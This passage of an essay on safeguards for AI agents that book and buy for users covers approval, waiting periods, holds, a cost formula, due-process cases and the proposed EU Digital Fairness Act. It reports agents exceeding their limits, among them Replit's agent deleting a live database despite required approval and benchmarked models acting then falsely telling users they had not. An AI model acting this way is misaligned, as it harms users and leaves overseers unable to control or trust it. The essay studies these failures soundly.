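The DAO's investors could get their money back because the fund's rules happened to make the thief wait about four weeks. An agent's provider could build in a delay on purpose. The agent would announce that it is about to book a room, wait an hour, and go ahead unless someone objects. The user with the $600 room might then have stopped the booking instead of arguing about a refund. But the delay would apply to every booking, including the many the agent gets right, and some of those rooms would sell to someone else during the wait.

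### Four ways to hold an agent back

A provider can require the agent to show the user a room and get her approval before booking it. Alternatively, the agent can tell her that it is going to book the room, then do so after a waiting period unless she stops it. If she is asleep the whole time, the agent will still book the room and she will have to pay for it, whereas an agent that needed her approval would not have booked it.

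A provisional booking, or hold, needs the hotel's cooperation, because the hotel has to take the room off sale for a few hours while the user decides. US airlines already have to offer something similar. If a customer books at least seven days before departure, the airline must either hold the seat at the quoted price for 24 hours without payment or let her cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. The airline chooses which option to offer, and its choice matters if the customer forgets to act, because a hold then lapses but a purchase stands. The rule does not cover hotels.

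In staged execution, the agent does a small part of the task and waits for a check before doing the rest. For example, an agent booking 60 rooms for a company conference could book three first, and the confirmation might show that the hotel is in Naples, Florida, instead of Naples, Italy. Staging doesn't help when the task is to book a single room.

The agent should have needed approval from the user who wrote "do not book" before it could book anything. With only a waiting period, she would have had to stop something she had already forbidden. A waiting period is better suited to actions the user has requested in general terms, where going ahead is probably right.

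The software around the agent has to enforce whichever method the provider chooses, because the agent may not follow an instruction to pause. Replit's agent deleted a live database even though its instructions required human approval.

### Who can use the time?

A waiting period helps only if someone hears about the action, understands it and has the power to stop it. The chance of preventing a mistake is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose the user sees 90 percent of her agent's notices within the hour, recognizes 70 percent of the mistakes in the notices she sees, and manages to stop 80 percent of those in time. She then prevents about half of all mistakes (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504). A longer wait would mainly help her see more notices and stop more of the mistakes she recognizes. To help her recognize more mistakes, the notice has to include details such as "Naples, Florida,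 $600, no refund" rather than just "Booking your hotel".

Shi and DiFranzo would have people focus on actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect someone other than the user. They also warn that an agent may have to stop before deleting a file but not before sending a message.

Bystanders usually don't learn of an action until it is over. The stranger at the Australian gym, Shambaugh and the car rental customers in the PocketOS case seem to have had no warning. These are only three cases, but they share a cause. The agent reports to its user, and the provider often has no way to contact anyone else.

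However long an agent waits, a bystander cannot stop an action he has no chance of hearing about. The gym could fix this by holding a change until it has warned the person who would lose a place. The hotel cannot warn the traveller who would have wanted the last room, because it does not know who he is until he asks for a room.

### Hearings before and after a loss

US courts have faced a similar choice for decades in disputes over government benefits. A government can hear a person's objections before it stops their payments, or it can stop the payments first and pay what it withheld if it was wrong.

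The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned welfare recipients in New York City. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first discussed it with them. If the doubts remained and a supervisor agreed, the city sent the recipient a letter with its reasons for stopping payments. The recipient had seven days to request a review by a higher official and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, the payments stopped at once. Only then could the recipient have a full hearing, where they could speak and question witnesses. A recipient who won received all the money withheld.

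The U.S. Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first. Someone who depends on welfare for food and rent cannot get by while waiting for a possible refund, and struggling to find the next meal also makes it harder to fight an official decision. State rules required a hearing within 10 working days and a decision within 12 more, but officials did not keep to those limits.

Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. George Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it had tentatively concluded he was no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing, but the agency did not change its mind. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed three factors:

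1. how important the interest at stake is to the person who may lose it;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistaken loss, and how much an additional safeguard would help;
3. what the additional safeguard would cost the government in money and administration.

On the first factor, disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the majority expected someone whose benefits were wrongly stopped to suffer less than someone who wrongly lost welfare. On the second, the decision to stop benefits rested mainly on medical reports, which officials can assess on paper. On the third, an earlier hearing for everyone who asked would be expensive. Eldridge could have a hearing later and recover the missing payments if he won.

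The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, citing reversal rates from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of those appealed to a hearing. This is the same problem with overturn rates described earlier. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that after the payments stopped, Eldridge lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession. Back payments would not have undone those losses, so the majority probably underestimated the first factor in Eldridge's case.

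Even so, Eldridge had more protection than most people an agent affects. The state told him what it planned to do and why, let him see the evidence, and gave him a chance to reply before it acted, while the stranger at the gym had none of these protections.

The two cases interpret a constitutional duty that binds governments, so a state agency that used an AI agent to stop benefits would have to comply, but a gym or an airline would not. The reasoning is still useful for private companies' agents, because their designers also have to weigh the harm to the person, the chance of preventing it and the burden of trying.

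### A rule for deciding when to wait

These considerations can be turned into a calculation. An agent should wait if

*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *d* the chance that someone catches the mistake during the wait, *r* the share of the loss that people could recover later anyway, and *L* the loss. *C* is the cost of the delay plus the cost of mistaken objections, averaged over all actions of this kind.

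Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 2 percent of its hotel bookings, and the user catches half of the mistakes if the agent waits before booking. She could expect to recover about 25 percent of the price of the non-refundable $600 room later, so waiting saves an average of $4.50 per booking (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.75 × $600). If the room has generous cancellation terms and she could recover 95 percent, waiting saves only $0.30. If each wait costs $1, the agent should wait before booking the non-refundable room but not the refundable one.

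These inputs are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured them for hotel bookings. The table therefore gives the lowest value of each input at which a $1 wait still breaks even, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Input | Value in the example | Lowest value, non-refundable room | Lowest value, refundable room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake (*p*) | 2% | 0.44% | 6.7% |
| Chance of catching it in time (*d*) | 50% | 11% | None: even 100% is not enough |
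| Loss (*L*) | $600 | $133 | $2,000 |

The provider usually knows the price of the room, so *L* is probably close. The chance of a mistake could easily be ten times higher or lower, because it depends on the agent and on how clearly the user writes. The chance of catching a mistake can drop to zero when nobody receives the notice. A change in the recoverable share matters most when the share is high. A fall from 95 to 90 percent doubles the benefit of waiting, while a fall from 25 to 20 percent hardly changes it.

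The cost of waiting varies just as much. If the room has a 1 percent chance of selling during the hour and the next best one costs $100 more, the delay costs about $1 per booking. On a busy holiday weekend the chance might be 10 percent, which raises the cost to $10, so the agent should book even the non-refundable room at once. Mistaken objections add another $0.50 per booking if one user in 200 stops a good booking and pays $100 more for another room.

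The same method helps to choose how long to wait. If waiting eight hours instead of one would raise the chance of catching a mistake from 50 to 80 percent, the longer wait saves another $2.70 on the non-refundable room. It is worthwhile only if the extra seven hours cost less than that.

A refund can shift a loss to someone else instead of reducing it. If the hotel resells the room and returns $570, the user and the hotel together save 95 percent of the loss. If the user's bank takes the $570 from a hotel left with an empty room, she recovers 95 percent of her loss, but their combined loss is unchanged. A provider that counts only its own user's losses will therefore make its agent wait too rarely.

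The loss can also be much larger than the price. A user with $700 in her account may miss her rent because of a $600 booking, and a later refund will not cover the late fee or undo the eviction notice. That was the reasoning in *Goldberg*, and it supports letting users with little money choose longer waits.

### Do people object when they have the chance?

Cooling-off periods let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed US merchants who must tell customers about this right, and they reported that very few customers used it. That could mean the customers were happy, had not read the notice, or were embarrassed to go back on a deal. Only the last two explanations would suggest that a waiting period for agents is useless.

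People return things when they notice a problem and the process is easy. The National Retail Federation, a US trade group, reported that retailers expected customers to return about 17 percent of sales in 2024. A shirt that doesn't fit is easier to notice than a cancellation clause in a contract. Europe's 14-day right of withdrawal works partly because it starts when the goods arrive and buyers can see what is wrong with them. A hotel booking gives the buyer nothing to inspect on delivery, so the agent's notice has to make the mistake just as obvious.

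An approval rule can fail because people get used to clicking "yes". Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding tool Claude Code approved 93 percent of permission requests. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found similar behavior among doctors, who overrode between 49 and 96 percent of computer warnings about the drugs they were prescribing.

These figures don't prove that people approve without thinking. If 93 percent of the requests were harmless, users who read every one would approve 93 percent of them. Many of the drug warnings were also irrelevant to the patient. To measure carelessness, a provider would have to insert some requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they approve. Shi and DiFranzo warn about approval fatigue but did not measure it.

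Experienced users seem to prefer watching an agent to approving each of its actions. Anthropic's study of agents' autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Programmers watching a screen are not typical of people who delegate their travel plans, but these results are a reason to think some users would rather have notice and a stop button than a long series of questions.

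Both kinds of evidence favor asking rarely. An agent that interrupts its user twice a month, each time about something expensive, will probably get more careful answers than one that asks 30 times a day.

### Do agents know when not to act?

An agent that could recognize its own doubtful actions would need to pause only for those. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one version of the task and refuse or ask a question on the other. The two versions differ in a single respect, such as a missing detail, a contradictory condition or a tool that fails. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

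The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 percent. On average, the models succeeded in 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 percent of those where they should not. They were worst at detecting conflicting evidence, such as a file and an official register giving different dates for the same document, and best at detecting that they lacked a suitable tool.

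The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5 percent of tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email, and in 61.8 percent of tasks that asked only for information. In 74 percent of the failures where the problem emerged partway through a task, a tool had already returned the warning sign and the agent carried on.

Some agents acted first and objected afterwards. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook it under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6 percent of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user it had not. A user who believed such a message would have no reason to look for the damage while it could still be undone. In another task, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have questioned,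 and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

AI wrote the simulated tasks, although human reviewers approved at least 94 percent of a sample, and each model tried each task only once. The models tested are also older than the best ones available now. In the Claude and Gemini families, newer models were better at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at acting but worse at holding back. Today's agents may well do better, but a provider can't assume that a more capable model is also more cautious.

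Until a provider has tested this for its own agent, fixed rules in the surrounding software should decide when the agent pauses. These rules can be crude, such as "Stop before any non-refundable payment above $130", which the software can apply without relying on the model to detect anything. In the hotel example, a wait that costs $1 pays for itself once the payment reaches roughly $130.

### What the EU's Digital Fairness Act would require

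The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, published on 11 November 2026, would give EU consumers a say in when their agents must ask them before acting. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

Article 26 covers businesses that offer consumers software able to make contracts for them. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, explains that this includes both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

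- She confirms every contract the agent proposes.
- She confirms only some contracts, according to criteria she sets, such as a maximum price.
- She confirms none, and the agent makes contracts by itself.

She could change the setting at any time. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the business would have to send her a lasting record of her choice, and she could limit how long the choice remains valid. When the agent asks her to confirm, it would first have to show her the price and the seller's identity.

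Even if she chose the third setting, the agent would have to disclose any conflict of interest its provider has involving the seller, such as a payment for proposing the contract, and get her confirmation. An agent whose provider earns a commission from a hotel would have to ask before booking a room there, while one funded only by subscription fees could book it directly. Requiring approval makes sense here because a conflict of interest makes a bad choice more likely and the user cannot see the conflict herself. But if most shopping agents earn commissions, most purchases will trigger a request, and users may start approving requests out of habit.

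Article 27 would relax the duty to provide information when both sides of a transaction use automated systems. Lawyers at William Fry note that consumers would keep their other rights even if they let the agent act alone.

The proposal requires a choice about confirmation but no delay before the agent acts. Under the first setting, the agent acts as soon as the user agrees, and under the third, it can act immediately without telling her beforehand. None of the settings gives a bystander notice or a chance to object. If the user with the $600 room had chosen to confirm every contract, she would benefit, because a provider whose agent booked without asking would have broken the rule. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a breach of the new duties would count as an unfair commercial practice in itself, and the Commission could fine companies up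 to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases.

Article 26 excludes financial services, so an agent that takes out a loan or buys shares for a consumer would not have to offer the three settings. The gap is odd because such contracts can cost far more than a hotel room. Freshfields points to a directive that partly fills it by giving consumers who buy financial services at a distance a right to human intervention before the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. But talking to someone at the bank does not stop the customer's own agent from acting.

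*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that the law should distinguish an agent whose user confirms each step from one that makes transactions autonomously. The three settings would at least record which kind of agent the user had chosen, which could help settle a later dispute about the agent's authority.

Users may not make this choice carefully. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) criticizes other parts of the proposal for leaving people to protect themselves through repeated choices, as cookie banners do. It does not analyse the rules on agents, but the same criticism could apply to a question asked when someone first opens an app, before the agent has made any mistakes. Users would give a better-informed answer if they were asked again after the first ten purchases.

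### Objections to making agents wait

If the agent waits, the user may lose what she wanted. When only one hotel room is left, an hour's delay may mean no room, and the same goes for concert tickets and cheap flights. This is a good argument for letting users set limits in advance, such as "any room in the centre of Naples, Italy, under $700", and allowing the agent to book at once within them. The argument is weaker when the hotel has 40 free rooms, because waiting then carries little risk.

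A hold would let the user wait without losing the room, but at the hotel's expense. During the hold, she can take the room or drop it for something cheaper, at no charge. Agents make this worse, because one agent could hold rooms in ten hotels and release nine of them the next morning. Suppose a hold on the night before arrival creates a 5 percent chance that the $600 room stays empty. Each hold then costs the hotel $30 on average, far more than the $4.50 saved by avoiding mistakes. Three months ahead, the chance might be 0.1 percent and the cost $0.60.

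Holds should therefore be short, limited in number for each customer, and unavailable close to the date, like the seven-day limit in the airline rule. A hotel could also charge a few dollars for each hold. A law that forced hotels to offer free holds on every room would probably end the cheaper non-refundable rates that many travellers knowingly choose.

Some tasks can't wait. If an agent notices that someone is using a stolen card, it should block the card first and ask afterwards. *Goldberg* recognized similar exceptions, such as letting officials seize spoiled food or a mislabelled vitamin product before a hearing to protect the public. A mandatory delay can also prolong the harm from a mistake. In September 2021, an update to Compound, a lending program on the Ethereum blockchain, began to give some users far too many tokens. Every change to the program, including the repair, had to go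 through a process lasting about a week, and users received tokens worth tens of millions of dollars.

So an agent should be able to stop something faster than it can start it, as long as it can lift the block later. Blocking a card meets this condition, but deleting a database does not. PocketOS's agent badly misjudged what its situation required, so the user or the provider should decide beforehand which emergencies justify skipping the wait.

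**Objections from rivals.** If a gym lets people object before an agent changes the waiting list, the member in fifth place has a reason to object to anyone who might move ahead of him. When a company has to announce its agent's orders, a competitor may object just to delay them, or use the notice to make the supplier a better offer. The remedy is to let people stop an action only if they would lose something they already have, such as a place, a booking or a file. Others could comment but not delay it. Each person should be able to pause an action only once, and a reviewer should decide quickly. Requiring a deposit would also discourage baseless objections, but it would exclude some of the people with the most to lose.

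Reid and colleagues warn that human oversight of groups of agents can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, a person can't review each one, but most don't need review. If 0.8 percent are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a person would have 80 to review, which would take an hour and 20 minutes at a minute each. This works only if the software identifies the irreversible actions correctly.

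Where even that is too much, a separate program can do the review during the wait. It can compare the order with the user's original message in a few seconds, and would probably detect the contradiction between "do not book" and a booking. The reviewer should not be the same model in the same conversation, because it may repeat its own mistake. A person could then check only the cases the program flags and a random sample of the rest. Trading agents that act within milliseconds can't wait even a few seconds, so their users have to rely on limits on each trade and on the day's total loss.

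### Which safeguard suits which action?

The recommendations in the table assume that the software around the agent enforces them. They apply to typical cases, but an unusually high price or a vague instruction would justify more caution.

| Action | Safeguard | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching, reading, or editing a private file that has a saved copy | Act at once and tell the user | The user can restore the earlier version |
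| Buying an inexpensive item that the shop will take back | Act at once within a spending limit and tell the user | Waiting saves less than it costs |
| Booking a non-refundable room when plenty are available | Ask for approval, showing the place, date, price and cancellation terms | The loss is hard to recover and a delay costs little |
| Booking one of the last rooms or tickets while the user is away | Act within limits the user approved earlier, or use a short hold if the seller offers one | The user may lose the room or ticket |
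| Buying from a seller that pays the agent's provider | Disclose the payment and ask for approval | The user can't see the conflict of interest |
| Sending one ordinary email to an outsider | Wait briefly, with a button to cancel | The user may spot a mistake at once, and a short delay is harmless |
| Sending thousands of emails or changing thousands of records | Do a few first, check them, then continue | One mistake would repeat itself thousands of times |
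| Deleting data | Hide the data for a set period before erasing it | People often notice a missing file only later |
| Sending a large final payment to a new recipient | Ask for approval, then wait before sending | The user has no right to reverse it |
| Removing someone's place, booking or job | Tell that person the reasons and let them reply before the change | Only they may know that it is a mistake, and the user's approval does not protect them |
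| Publishing claims about a named person | Have a human check the text before publication | Readers may believe a false claim before anyone corrects it |
| Blocking a stolen card or pausing a faulty process | Act at once, then let a person review it quickly | Delay increases the harm, and a person can lift the block |
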